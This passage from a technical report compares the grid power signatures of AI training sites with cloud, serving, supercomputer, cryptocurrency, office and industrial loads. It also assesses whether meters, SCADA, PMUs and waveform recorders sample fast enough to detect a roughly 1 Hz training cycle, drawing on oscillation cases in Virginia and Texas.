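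A second profile from the white paper reappears in *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026) by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit organisation of power engineers. It has three plots, one covering 14 hours, one about two minutes and one five seconds. The 14-hour plot, which ESIG calls illustrative, has a scale that goes up to 500 MW. The two shorter plots have a scale from 50% to 100% of full demand and show variation from second to second and within a second. In the text, ESIG describes facilities that raise and lower their load by up to 60% of their rating every few seconds. At a 100 MW site, a 60% change would be 60 MW, at least four times what Dominion measured.

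Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) also reproduce a NERC profile in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, and describe the profile as representative of a real AI data centre. They write that training iterations repeat at 0.1–1 Hz and that faster fluctuations during the computing phase may reach 5–59 Hz. These are typical ranges, not readings from the plotted site. They add that American Electric Power (AEP), a large US utility, has reported similar cyclic profiles of AI training, but they give no size or frequency for AEP's measurements.

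Several reports reprint the same few traces, so there is less public evidence than the number of reports suggests. In *Large Loads*, another ESIG report, Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) illustrate AI training with Choukse and colleagues' trace, which shows GPU power rather than power at a grid connection. They warn that the pattern of a GPU or a rack can look different once the loads of many racks and buildings combine at the grid connection. The NERC recording partly avoids this problem because it covers a 50 MW block, but that block is only a quarter of its site.

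Meier and colleagues also describe slower events that a grid company should be able to see. They write that a crash can remove 30–50% of the active load, and that jobs may stop and restart tens of times a day. Meta's Llama 3 run had fewer interruptions, about nine a day.

### The 14.7 Hz oscillation

Dominion's operators had good reason to suspect an instability in 2025 because they had seen a real one in another part of the grid with many data centres. The voltage there oscillated at 14.7 Hz. According to Shamseldein and colleagues, the oscillation was sustained and grew, particularly after nearby hydroelectric plants reduced their output. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute it to power-electronics controls rather than a cycle in the computing. They classify a 2024 oscillation at a Texas cryptocurrency site the same way.

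Such an oscillation can arise through feedback, even when the servers' workload is steady. Data centres take power through converters, electronic devices that constantly adjust the current they draw in response to the grid's voltage. On a strong grid these adjustments barely affect the voltage, but on a weak one each adjustment changes the voltage, and the converter reacts to that change, which moves the voltage again. If the converter reacts slightly too late or too strongly, the oscillation persists or grows. Chatterjee and colleagues list poor controller settings, operation at high load and interactions between several converters as possible triggers.

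The two Dominion cases differ in ways that a utility can measure.

| | 0.4 Hz case | 14.7 Hz case |
|---|---|---|
| Where the oscillation was prominent | Active power | Voltage |
| When the local grid became weaker | The cycle at the data centre did not change | The oscillation grew |
| Attributed cause | The site's own pattern of use | Controls of power electronics |

The response to a weaker grid is probably the most useful of these differences. A training job's pace should not change when a power line goes out, provided the voltage stays within limits, whereas a feedback oscillation depends on the surrounding grid. Dominion could make this comparison in 2025 only because a line happened to fail while the recorders were running.

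Frequency is a less reliable way to identify the cause, because the ripple within the computing phase can also be near 15 Hz. A utility that found a 15 Hz oscillation at a data centre would need other evidence to tell whether the computing or the converters caused it. The cycles that Dominion found between 0.2 and 0.7 Hz are easier to distinguish from fast converter oscillations, but slow swings can also come from the grid itself.

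### The grid's own frequencies

Large grids have natural frequencies at which groups of distant generators swing against one another. A load that fluctuates at one of these frequencies can build up a swing much larger than the fluctuation itself. ESIG reprints a NERC list of the main frequencies as of November 2021. The eastern grid, which includes Virginia, has them at 0.16–0.22, 0.23–0.24 and 0.29–0.32 Hz. The Texas grid has one at 0.62–0.73 Hz, and the western grid has several between 0.20 and 0.90 Hz.

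The most common rhythm at the Dominion site, 0.2 Hz, is within the lowest of the three eastern ranges, while the 0.4 Hz rhythm that set off the alarms is outside all of them. The reassuring check on the nearby power plant covered only the 0.4 Hz swing, so it does not show how the 0.2 Hz pattern affected the wider grid. Mishra and colleagues ask whether data centres need limits at particular frequencies, depending on where they connect.

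This overlap also makes training harder to detect. A 0.2 Hz oscillation recorded on a transmission line could come from a data centre, from distant generators, or from a data centre that is making those generators oscillate. Measuring the customer's own feed helps, as it did in Virginia, because engineers can then compare the load with the lines around it.

Higher-frequency load swings could damage individual generators, whose long shafts can twist back and forth at their natural frequencies. ESIG simulated a large generator near an AI data centre, with a shaft frequency of 14 Hz. The simulated load swung by about 200 MW at 1 Hz and 50 MW at 14 Hz. The 14 Hz swing matched the shaft's natural frequency, and the torque between turbine and generator grew to about four times its normal full-load value. A grid company therefore has reasons to look for these swings other than finding out what a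 customer computes.

### Sudden losses of load and what to monitor

Grid companies have seen larger changes at data centres than any of these swings, and some were unrelated to computing. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia disturbed the voltage, and about 1,500 MW of load, much of it data centres, left the grid almost at once. The sites' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power, although they had not lost their grid connection. Mishra and colleagues put the number of affected substations at 25–30.

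In a power record, such an event could look like the crash of a very large training job. Voltage data would help tell them apart, because a grid fault causes a voltage dip before the load falls. Recovery times may also differ. According to Meier and colleagues, backup generators usually have to run for at least 20–30 minutes once started, whereas a crashed job can restart within minutes.

These losses led NERC to prepare a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, for release on 4 May 2026. Developments Today's *Grid planners are confronting a new reliability risk from very large loads* reports that the alert followed several events in the eastern and Texas grids in which customers' own equipment disconnected 1,000 MW or more of load. It describes the alert as a response to computing loads that disconnect suddenly, and does not mention regular swings or new monitoring of them.

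ESIG's recommendations do cover swings. When it announced *Large Load Disturbance Events*, a report on recent incidents, ESIG called for high-resolution meters at each facility as well as on the feeders that supply it. In its performance report, ESIG recommends at least 100 samples a second, enough in principle to capture cycles up to just under 50 Hz. According to Eubanks, the utility Evergy has begun to require high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites in Missouri, mainly to measure distortion of the voltage and current waves and other effects on the grid.

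ESIG also recommends that the owners of large loads keep their recordings for at least 20 days, which is long enough to investigate a disturbance. At the Dominion site, where each pattern lasted for days or longer, a 20-day record could have contained only one steady rhythm, with no sign that it would change.

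## How do other data centres, offices and factories draw power?

Many electricity customers have loads that partly resemble AI training. A cryptocurrency mine can draw steady power for weeks, and an arc furnace can change its power draw by tens of megawatts within a second. An analyst has to compare loads over weeks, days, minutes and seconds, because a match on one time scale is weak evidence that two loads are alike overall.

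The load factor and the day-to-night ratio describe how a load varies over the slower time scales. A flat load has a load factor close to 1. The day-to-night ratio compares average power in 12 daytime hours with the average in the other 12. Few publications report this ratio, but its maximum can be calculated from the load's mean μ and standard deviation σ as (μ + σ) ÷ (μ − σ). With a mean of 10 MW and a standard deviation of 1 MW, the ratio can't exceed 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.22. A load reaches this limit only if it stays at one level all day and another all night. Weekends, seasons and random changes add to the standard deviation without widening the gap between day and night, so the true ratio is usually lower. The limits given below are calculated from published means and standard deviations.

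### Colocation and cloud sites

The colocation site that Vercellino and colleagues simulated had a load factor of 0.39 to 0.81. Its day-to-night ratio was at most 2.6 when customers used 40% of the servers and at most 1.9 when they used 80%. The load was highest on Thursday and Saturday evenings, a pattern that came from the job records of an AI laboratory in Shanghai. The simulation advanced in one-minute steps, so it doesn't show how the load changed from second to second.

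*A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (Koksal, Barry and Sel, 2026) estimates the power of 3,989 Alibaba cloud servers over six days. The servers ran online services alongside background jobs. Their combined power averaged 2,841 kW, with a standard deviation of 299 kW, and exceeded 3,609 kW only 1% of the time. The load factor was therefore at most 0.79, and the day-to-night ratio at most 1.24.

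The same figures show how much power varies from minute to minute. The typical change between consecutive readings is σ × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between them. For the Alibaba servers, r was 0.949, so the typical change was about 95 kW, or 3.4% of the average. Koksal and colleagues calculated power from how busy the processors were, assuming a straight-line relationship, and left out cooling, so a meter at the site might show a somewhat different pattern.

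A cluster full of training jobs can also have an ordinary load pattern. Koksal and colleagues similarly estimated the power drawn by 420 servers in a Microsoft cluster where many users trained neural networks in October 2017. Power averaged 288 kW with a standard deviation of only 15 kW, which limits the load factor to 0.92 and the day-to-night ratio to 1.11. Power typically changed by about 1% from one minute to the next. The jobs were separate, so nothing made the whole cluster pause at once.

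Planning studies often assume data centre loads are flatter than these estimates suggest. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) uses a load factor of 0.90. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a synthetic profile from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tool for a site running mixed AI work. The profile averages 83.3 MW and peaks at 87.9 MW, a load factor of 0.95. The NERC white paper that Eubanks submitted in Missouri describes cloud sites as having high load factors and fairly static consumption, but gives no figure.

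A load factor can be misleading if an analyst divides by approved capacity instead of the highest measured power. Butler reports in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* that a group of Texas data centres with 2,805 MW of approved capacity had never drawn more than 1,397 MW by February 2025. Dividing by approved capacity would give these sites a load factor of no more than 0.5, even if their load were perfectly flat.

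### Sites that serve AI models

Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. The GPU first processes the whole request, a stage called prefill that needs heavy computing. It then generates the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode that draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a server's power draw as it moves between prefill, decode and idling. Because requests vary in length and arrival time, servers usually go through these stages at different times.

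The result is fast but irregular variation in power. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) attributes this to the mix of long and short requests, and reports tests of a common software setting that splits long requests into chunks. The setting made a GPU's power change much more slowly but left its peak almost the same. An operator can therefore alter how quickly a serving site's load varies without changing the model or the hardware.

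When GPUs share one model, their power draw rises and falls together, as it did when Wang and colleagues divided a 14-billion-parameter model among four H100s. The four drew about 1.75 kW in total. A large site would have thousands of such groups. If 10,000 of them each varied by 300 W around that average, independently of one another, their total draw would average 17.5 MW and typically vary by 30 kW, or 0.2%. A sudden rush of requests could raise the draw of many groups at once, but it would not recur every second.

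Measurements from working clusters support this averaging. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) found that the peak power of serving clusters stayed about 20% below their allocated power, because servers reached their high-power stages at different times. Vercellino and colleagues cite the same research for a margin of only about 3% in training clusters, because their servers peak together.

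The power use of a serving site follows user demand over the day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW serving site with request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. The load factor ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, and the day-to-night ratio was at most 1.8. The load was flattest when the servers were 80% busy on average, but the site then failed to process about 15% of requests. A commercial operator would probably add servers before reaching that point, or fill quiet hours with work that can wait.

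Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, describe serving loads as relatively low on average, with bursts and a clear daily cycle, though their plot is simulated. Under steady demand, however, the four-GPU servers in the Vercellino team's tests drew about 2.8 kW, roughly 80% of their rated power. The low average is therefore probably due more to quiet hours and spare servers than to the power needed for serving itself.

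The amount of very fast variation in power may not distinguish serving from training. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analysed five of the Vercellino team's recordings, covering both kinds of work, and found that changes faster than a second accounted for less than 1% of the variance in GPU power in each. The standard deviation of those changes was therefore less than a tenth of the total. Regularity is a better clue, because training repeats the same steps while users' requests arrive irregularly.

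### Scientific supercomputers

Some scientific simulations work much like training. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns some to each processor. The processors calculate one short time step, exchange values along the edges of their blocks and begin the next step. If one such job uses a whole supercomputer, the machine's power draw can also rise and fall at a regular rate.

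Most data centres run many jobs side by side. Koksal and colleagues analysed power readings taken every 30 seconds from 74 racks at the Ohio Supercomputer Center over six days in March 2026. Power averaged 884 kW, with a standard deviation of 50 kW. The load factor was at most 0.90 and the day-to-night ratio at most 1.12. Consecutive readings typically differed by about 4 kW, or 0.4%.

Over weeks, this centre's load was nearly as flat as a training site's. It varied more over hours. Power clustered around four or five levels, and the simplified model that Koksal and colleagues fitted to the record switches between 814 kW and 954 kW about every two hours. A long training run, by contrast, would return to the same high level after each interruption. Supercomputer centres also often limit a job to a day or two, so a repeating power pattern from one simulation would seldom last for weeks. The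 Ohio readings were too far apart to show whether any job had a cycle of about a second.

### Cryptocurrency mines

A Bitcoin mine contains thousands of machines that guess at solutions to a mathematical puzzle. Each machine works independently of the others' results, so nothing makes them pause together, and they draw nearly constant power for as long as the owner leaves them on. In an ordinary week, a mine's load is at least as steady as a training run's.

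The difference appears when electricity becomes expensive. In *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024) studied hourly data from 2022 for one zone of the Texas grid, where cryptocurrency mines made up most of the recorded load. The load averaged 371 MW, with a standard deviation of 71 MW. It was usually near the top of its range, with rare but deep drops. The day-to-night ratio was at most 1.47, and that limit is probably too high because the mines were also growing during the year.

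Many of the drops are meant to save money. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, divides the cost of power lines among customers according to their use in four 15-minute intervals, the busiest one in each month from June to September. In an example from Majumder and colleagues, a 500 MW mine that ran at full power in all four would pay nearly $30 million a year. Nobody knows which intervals will count until afterwards, so mines cut their power on many hot afternoons. If a mine shut down for three hours on 60 afternoons and ran at constant power the rest of the year, its annual load factor would still be 0.98.

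Daily timing therefore sets mines apart better than the load factor does. In the Majumder team's summer data, total demand in Texas rose with daytime temperature (a correlation of 0.89), while mining load fell (−0.40). *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) shows repeated cuts in a week of readings from Ward County, Texas, in July 2022. Majumder and colleagues found no link between the short-term momentum of Bitcoin's price and daily power use. Mines also differ in how much they cut back, and ERCOT found that some large loads cut less than half of their demand when electricity prices were high.

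A cryptocurrency mine can switch off very quickly. NERC's white paper includes a recording of one that cut 298 MW in 25 seconds, an average of 12 MW per second. The white paper also reports that the load of xAI's Colossus training cluster in Memphis can change by 35–70 MW or more within a minute as a model starts or stops. Grid faults also cause mines to drop load. Mughees and colleagues list 26 disturbances between January 2023 and September 2025 in which mines in Texas shed more than 100 MW, or 17% to 95% of their load before the disturbance.

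That mine's power had been oscillating by about 25 MW from peak to trough before its 298 MW cut. An off-site telecommunications failure had disrupted the load's controls, and the operator ordered the cut. The oscillation was larger than the 10–15 MW swing at the Dominion data centre in Virginia, and it was unrelated to training.

Growth and shutdowns also keep large computing loads from reaching their highest power together. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that the individual peaks of large Texas loads added up to 4,616 MW, but their highest combined demand was 3,352 MW. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines made up more than 90% of these loads. The first total is 1.38 times the second, which shows that individual sites varied more than their reputation for steady demand suggests, although the figures do not separate mines from other data centres.

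### Offices and shops

An office's load follows working hours. Suppose a building draws 1 MW from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays and 0.3 MW at all other times. Its average over the week is 0.55 MW, so its load factor is 0.55, and its weekday day-to-night ratio is 3.3. The load of a shop that opens at weekends varies less over the week. A supermarket's load also varies less over the day, because its refrigerators run all night.

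Weather changes the height of an office's daily peak, because air conditioning adds much more to the lighting and computer load on a hot afternoon than on a mild day. A training site also needs more cooling in hot weather, but its processors keep running at night and on Sundays. For most offices, a few weeks of 15-minute billing data are enough to see the difference.

An air conditioner's compressor switches on and off over minutes as the thermostat responds to the temperature. In a shop that draws 60 kW, a 10 kW compressor produces a clear step, perhaps every ten minutes. Lifts and pumps add smaller, irregular steps over seconds. A lift's 20 kW motor would change the 1 MW office's load by 2%.

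These steps tend to cancel when many buildings share a line. Even in a heatwave, thermostats switch millions of compressors at different moments, because buildings warm up at different rates. *From Barrier to Bridge* measures this cancelling with the diversity factor, the sum of customers' separate peaks divided by the peak of their combined load. The paper gives a typical range of 1.4 to 3.0 for power lines that serve homes.

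### Factories that run around the clock

Some factories draw steady power for weeks because stopping would spoil the product. A chip factory has to keep fans, chillers and vacuum pumps running to protect its clean rooms. An aluminium smelter passes a steady current through a long row of cells, and the metal begins to freeze if the current stops for several hours. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes both as loads that change slowly and draw several hundred megawatts, or in rare cases almost 2.4 GW. It includes no recordings of these loads, but such a plant should have a load factor and a day-to-night ratio close to 1.

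Cold stores also run continuously, but their power draw varies more over minutes and hours. Compressors switch on when warm goods arrive or doors stay open, and defrosting interrupts the cooling. Some operators chill the building further at night, when electricity is cheaper, and let it warm slightly during the day. The building's day-to-night ratio of power draw can then fall below 1.

A few of these plants also contain machines whose power draw pulses quickly and regularly. A reciprocating compressor squeezes gas with a piston, so its motor works harder at one point in each turn. At 300 turns a minute, the motor's power can pulse five times a second for as long as the machine runs. A flywheel reduces the pulse, and one compressor is usually a small part of a large plant's load. But a small plant with one big compressor could have a load that stays flat over the week apart from a fast, regular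 pulse.

### Furnaces, mills and welding lines

An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel. As the scrap shifts and collapses, the arc lengthens, breaks and restarts, so the power changes erratically within fractions of a second. NERC's white paper includes the power record of such a furnace and describes frequent on-off cycles with large, random fluctuations. The resulting voltage changes can make nearby lamps flicker.

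Readings from a slow meter are often enough to identify a steel furnace, because it stops between batches, while a training run doesn't need to stop so often. For example, a furnace might draw 100 MW for 40 minutes, then 5 MW for 20 minutes while workers pour out the steel and load more scrap. It would average 68 MW, a load factor of 0.68. If the melt begins at the start of a billing interval, successive 15-minute readings are 100, 100, 68 and 5 MW, and the pattern repeats every hour.

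The shape of the current can also help distinguish a furnace from computers. In NERC's example, a furnace's current had a component at twice the mains frequency that was 8.9% as large as the component at the mains frequency. Computer power supplies normally draw very little current at twice the mains frequency because they treat the positive and negative halves of the mains wave alike.

*From Barrier to Bridge* states that even the largest industrial loads lack the second-by-second volatility of AI training. This claim is reasonable for smelters and chip factories but not for arc furnaces. The same paper quotes a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centres with steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps".

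Rolling mills have a more regular cycle. Their motors draw high power while a slab passes between the rolls and much less between passes. If each pass makes the slab a quarter thinner without widening it, the slab becomes a third longer, because its volume stays the same. At constant rolling speed, the next pass takes a third longer. When a mill sends one slab back and forth, the periods of high power therefore get longer with each pass and start over with each new slab, unlike the iterations of a training run, which are nearly constant in length.

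On a car factory's welding line, a spot weld takes a fraction of a second. Dozens of robots weld at slightly different moments, so their power swings partly cancel, as those of cloud jobs do. The line may also have a slower cycle of about a minute, as each car moves to the next station. A stamping press's load pattern can be closer to that of training, because at 15 strokes a minute it repeats at 0.25 Hz, within the range of training frequencies. Breaks, tool changes and weekends would normally interrupt this cycle.

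### How these loads compare with training

The table lists the published figures and the worked examples. "At most" marks a limit calculated from published statistics. The training figures assume that one run fills the site, and their load factor is estimated from the share of time Meta's Llama 3 run spent training.

| Load | Load factor | Day-to-night ratio | Variation over seconds | Evidence for the figures |
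|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large synchronous training run | About 0.9 or more | About 1 | Regular, up to tens of per cent of site power | One run's uptime and short recordings |
| Colocation site with many jobs | 0.39–0.81 | At most 1.9–2.6 | Mostly cancels | Simulation based on measured jobs |
| Cloud site | At most 0.79 | At most 1.24 | Unknown; about 3% between minutes | Estimate from processor use |
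| AI serving site | 0.49–0.83 | At most 1.5–1.8 | Irregular; about 0.2% in the example | Simulation and worked example |
| Supercomputer centre | At most 0.90 | At most 1.12 | Unknown; 0.4% between 30-second readings | Six days of rack measurements |
| Cryptocurrency mines | Close to 1 apart from cuts | At most 1.47 | Small, except in shutdowns and faults | Hourly data for a group of mines |
| Office | 0.55 | 3.3 on weekdays | A few per cent, irregular | Worked example |
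| Chip factory or smelter | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Usually small | Descriptions without measurements |
| Cold store | High, varies with use | About 1 or lower | Small steps from compressors | General knowledge of the equipment |
| Arc furnace | 0.68 | Depends on shifts | Large and irregular | Worked example and one recording |
| Rolling mill, welding line or press | Depends on shifts | Depends on shifts | Large, sometimes regular | General knowledge of the equipment |

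A mine, chip factory, smelter, supercomputer centre or busy colocation site could draw steady power for a week, and a furnace or mill could cause fast swings. A plateau that lasts for weeks with a steady cycle near 1 Hz is much harder to explain without AI training, because the customer must run day and night while a large part of its equipment repeatedly slows down and speeds up together. Furnaces and mills stop between batches, and most process plants try to keep their machines running evenly.

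Training runs differ in speed, so the match does not have to be at exactly 1 Hz. But searching a wider range of frequencies also picks up more machines that repeat at a steady rate, such as presses.

At least one known 1 Hz cycle had a cause other than AI training. In 2023, according to NERC's white paper, power electronics at a large data centre in the US Midwest accidentally disturbed the grid once a second. Each disturbance set off an 11 Hz oscillation that soon died away. The strongest spectral lines in a recording of this pattern should be near 11 Hz, whereas a simple training cycle is usually strongest at the iteration frequency. A detector that checked only for a line at 1 Hz could confuse the two.

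The evidence that the combination is rare comes mainly from how the machines work. Records that cover days or months have readings 30 seconds to an hour apart, which is too infrequent to show a 1 Hz cycle. The fast recordings cover short periods at a few sites, which utilities often chose because something had gone wrong. A reliable estimate of how rare it is would need several readings per second for weeks, from a broad sample of ordinary customers that includes supercomputer centres and compressor plants.

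## Which measurements are fast enough to show the training cycle?

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) and waveform recorders are fast enough to capture a power cycle near 1 Hz. SCADA and fast-reporting customer meters can show slower cycles, but they may distort or miss a 1 Hz cycle. Utilities install the faster instruments mainly at transmission substations and their largest customers' sites, and many recorders save data only after a disturbance. The table gives typical properties, which vary between instrument models.

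| Instrument | How often it reports | What one reading covers | When it records | Where utilities have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-reporting customer meter | Every second to every minute | Usually an average over about a second or longer | Continuously, but the utility may not collect the data | Some homes and many large industrial sites |
| SCADA | Every 1–5 seconds | A momentary value or a short average | Continuously | Substations and the feeds of larger customers |
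| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 times a second | About 0.03–0.3 seconds | Continuously | Mostly transmission substations |
| Power-quality monitor | Often every 10 minutes | A summary of 0.2-second measurements | Summaries continuously, waveforms when triggered | Selected substations and customers |
| Fault or waveform recorder | About 1,000 to tens of thousands of samples a second | A single instant | Usually only when triggered | Transmission substations and some large customers |

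In Texas, a customer's size affects how closely the grid operator monitors it. Yazdanpanah's ERCOT slides, *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, define a large load as 75 MW or more. Smaller sites fall outside the large-load rules and may have nothing faster than a billing meter.

A site below the 75 MW threshold can still hold a large training run. With as many GPUs per megawatt as Meta's 150 MW site, a 74 MW site could hold about 41,000 GB200 GPUs. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 are rated at about 11 MW combined, and even with servers and cooling they would use far less than 75 MW.

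### Customer meters and SCADA

A customer meter may measure power much more often than the utility records it. Many Dutch household meters, for example, send a reading every second to a port where the customer can plug in a display, while the utility collects much coarser data. Meters at large industrial connections often calculate power at least once a second, but the utility may keep only the interval totals it needs for billing. In that case, changing what the utility collects could be cheaper than installing a new instrument.

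A meter that records one-second averages keeps about 94% of a smooth 0.2 Hz swing and 76% of a 0.4 Hz swing, but removes a 1 Hz swing completely. It could have captured the 0.2 and 0.4 Hz swings at Dominion's data centre in Virginia.

SCADA readings are seconds apart because control rooms mainly need to know whether lines and transformers are carrying too much current. With one momentary reading every four seconds, SCADA can capture only cycles longer than eight seconds. Cycles at 0.2 Hz and 0.7 Hz would both appear as a false 20-second cycle. The Dominion site had both cycles at different times, and an analyst with only SCADA readings could not have told them apart.

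Some SCADA systems send a new value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and some timestamp values when they reach the control room instead of when they were measured. Both practices make the timing uneven, which blurs spectral lines and makes the analysis harder.

SCADA works better for slower events. If a checkpoint stops the computing for a minute, readings every four seconds give about 15 points at low power. A crash with a slow restart gives more points. A very large swing can also be noticeable in slow data. Yazdanpanah lists an oscillation of about 40 MW that ERCOT saw in a large load's telemetry in July 2024, but gives neither its frequency nor its cause.

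### What PMUs record well

Even a PMU that reports 30 times a second gives 30 points for each cycle at 1 Hz. Most transmission utilities already run PMUs continuously to watch for slow oscillations between distant generators.

In their report for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Chatterjee and colleagues found that PMUs work very well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, a range that covers many iteration frequencies. The international PMU standard (IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1) requires P-class devices, which respond faster, to keep their error within 3% for oscillations from 0.1 to 2 Hz. M-class devices, which suppress interference more strongly, must meet the same limit up to 5 Hz. Reporting more than 30 times a second does not extend either guaranteed range.

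The PMU's filter weakens the oscillation at higher frequencies, because the filter is designed to isolate the 60 Hz wave and a rapidly changing load adds components to the current further from 60 Hz. The standard's reference P-class filter takes a weighted average over about two mains cycles. For an oscillation at frequency f in hertz, it keeps a fraction of the amplitude equal to [sin(πf/60) ÷ (πf/60)]², with angles in radians.

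| Frequency of the oscillation | Share of its height that remains |
|---:|---:|
| 1 Hz | 99.9% |
| 5 Hz | 98% |
| 10 Hz | 91% |
| 20 Hz | 68% |
| 27 Hz | 49% |

Real devices can weaken fast oscillations more than this. Chatterjee and colleagues fed artificial signals to a commercial PMU that reported 60 times a second. It preserved a 5 Hz oscillation and lost 9% of an 8 Hz one. It lost 72% of a 27 Hz oscillation in its P-class setting and nearly all of it in its M-class setting.

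Such losses can hide a breach of a utility's limits. The Long Island Power Authority has proposed a limit of 3.5 MW on oscillations between 5 and 55 Hz, which it would check with waveform data. When Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a 4.8 MW oscillation at 20 Hz, it exceeded the limit in waveform data but stayed below it in P-class PMU data. This fits the formula above, which reduces the oscillation to 68% of its size in the PMU data, or about 3.3 MW. At 1 Hz, both kinds of data showed essentially the same size.

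A PMU on a training site's feed should therefore measure the iteration cycle accurately but understate the faster ripple within the computing phase. A utility could correct the understated values if it knew the filter's response. Most manufacturers keep their filter designs secret, but a laboratory can estimate how much the filter weakens the signal by testing the PMU at a range of frequencies.

### Power-quality monitors

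Power-quality monitors check whether the voltage and current waves have the right size and shape. Under the usual international method (IEC 61000-4-30), a monitor analyses successive blocks of about 0.2 seconds and combines the results into values for longer periods, such as 10 minutes. The 0.2-second values would show a 1 Hz cycle fairly well, but utilities often keep only the longer-period values.

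A 0.2-second block also cannot separate two frequencies less than 5 Hz apart. Chatterjee and colleagues write that power-quality meters and flicker analysers generally lack the resolution to measure oscillations within narrow frequency bands. Many would need a significant redesign to do so.

### Fault and waveform recorders

Digital fault recorders sample the voltage and current waveforms, so they can capture the iteration cycle, the faster ripple and the shape of each mains wave. Utilities use them mainly to study short circuits and switching, so most save a short recording when a sudden disturbance triggers them.

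A recorder triggered by disturbances may never capture a training cycle, because a sustained oscillation can stay below its threshold. Even if something else triggered it, a five-second recording would contain only five iterations at 1 Hz, so an analyst could not tell whether the oscillation lasted for days.

Continuous recording solves this problem but produces a lot of data. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a Dominion pilot project that streamed waveforms from 66 substations at 16 samples per mains cycle. It generated about 3.9 terabytes a day, which would take almost nine hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link.

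Finding a training cycle requires much less data. A recorder could calculate power on site and send ten readings a second, or 864,000 a day for each feed. At eight bytes per reading, that is about 7 megabytes. Some new monitoring systems analyse the waveform near the recorder and send only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation they detect.

Reliability rules may bring disturbance recorders to more data centres. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that NERC now calls on transmission owners to install them at computing sites. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file, by 31 December 2026, reliability standards for connecting computing loads.

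Limits on power swings give utilities another reason to record continuously. Chatterjee and colleagues list a proposed ERCOT limit on repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. American Transmission Company, which serves the upper Midwest, sets its corresponding limit at 25 MW. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company allows swings of 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz but only 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz, assessed in steps of 0.1 Hz. Measuring in such narrow steps requires at least ten seconds of unbroken data. A utility that enforced such a limit all year would collect most of the data needed to look for training.

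Some events would remain ambiguous even with a recorder at the grid connection. If a site's power drops from 100 to 80 MW, its computers may have less work, or a fifth of its equipment may have switched to batteries. Albustami and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model under steady conditions, both changes produce identical voltage and current.

The transition can help distinguish a switch to batteries from a drop in computing. A switch to batteries can cut the grid current abruptly, whereas a change in computing first passes through the power supplies' capacitors and controls. In the models that Albustami and colleagues tested, a complete switch to batteries left a small current that was more than 99% reactive, compared with 28–45% after a drop in computing. The difference was less clear after a partial switch. This ambiguity matters most for crashes and other single drops, because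 backup equipment would not normally switch every second for days.

### The October 2024 oscillation in Texas

In October 2024, PMU data gave ERCOT the wrong frequency for a large oscillation at a cryptocurrency mine. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and has several ERCOT engineers among its authors. The site had raised its power draw to around 330 MW over the preceding week, then cut about 300 MW on 25 October. This is probably the same cut that NERC's white paper records, although the PMU data showed no preceding grid fault.

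According to PMU data with 30 reports a second, the site's power swung by 25 MW from peak to trough at 7.5 Hz before the cut. A fault recorder at the same location, which took 20 samples per mains cycle, or 1,200 a second, showed a swing of 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

The false frequency came from aliasing. At 30 reports a second, a PMU can correctly represent only oscillations below 15 Hz. A faster oscillation appears at a frequency equal to the difference between its true frequency and the nearest multiple of the reporting rate, so the 23 Hz oscillation appeared at 30 − 23 = 7 Hz.

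The difference between 7 and 7.5 Hz is consistent with rounding, since a true frequency of 22.5 Hz would appear as exactly 7.5 Hz. Engineers could not have distinguished a 22.5 Hz oscillation from a real one at 7.5 Hz using the PMU data alone.

Filtering probably explains most of the difference in size. The reference P-class filter would keep about 60% of a 23 Hz oscillation, reducing 50 MW to 30 MW, though the sources do not identify the filter in the actual PMU. Yazdanpanah dates the 50 MW swing to 25 October, whereas Fan and colleagues take that figure from a follow-up test on 1 November. In conference slides from March 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues give the PMU's figure as 15–20 MW instead of 25 MW.

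The oscillation appeared when the load reached about 320 MW and stopped when the operator reduced the load. A firmware upgrade eventually fixed the problem. Fan and colleagues attribute the oscillation to feedback between the grid voltage and the controllers in the machines' power supplies, which draw more current when the voltage on an internal capacitor falls. In their simplified model, the strength of this feedback grows with the square of the site's current, so halving the current reduces the feedback to a quarter.

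Fan and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in a detailed simulation based on a commercial mining machine. They had no model of the site from its owner, and they do not extend their explanation to other oscillations at data centres. Still, the oscillation depended on load level and a firmware change stopped it, which points to the power electronics rather than synchronised computing.

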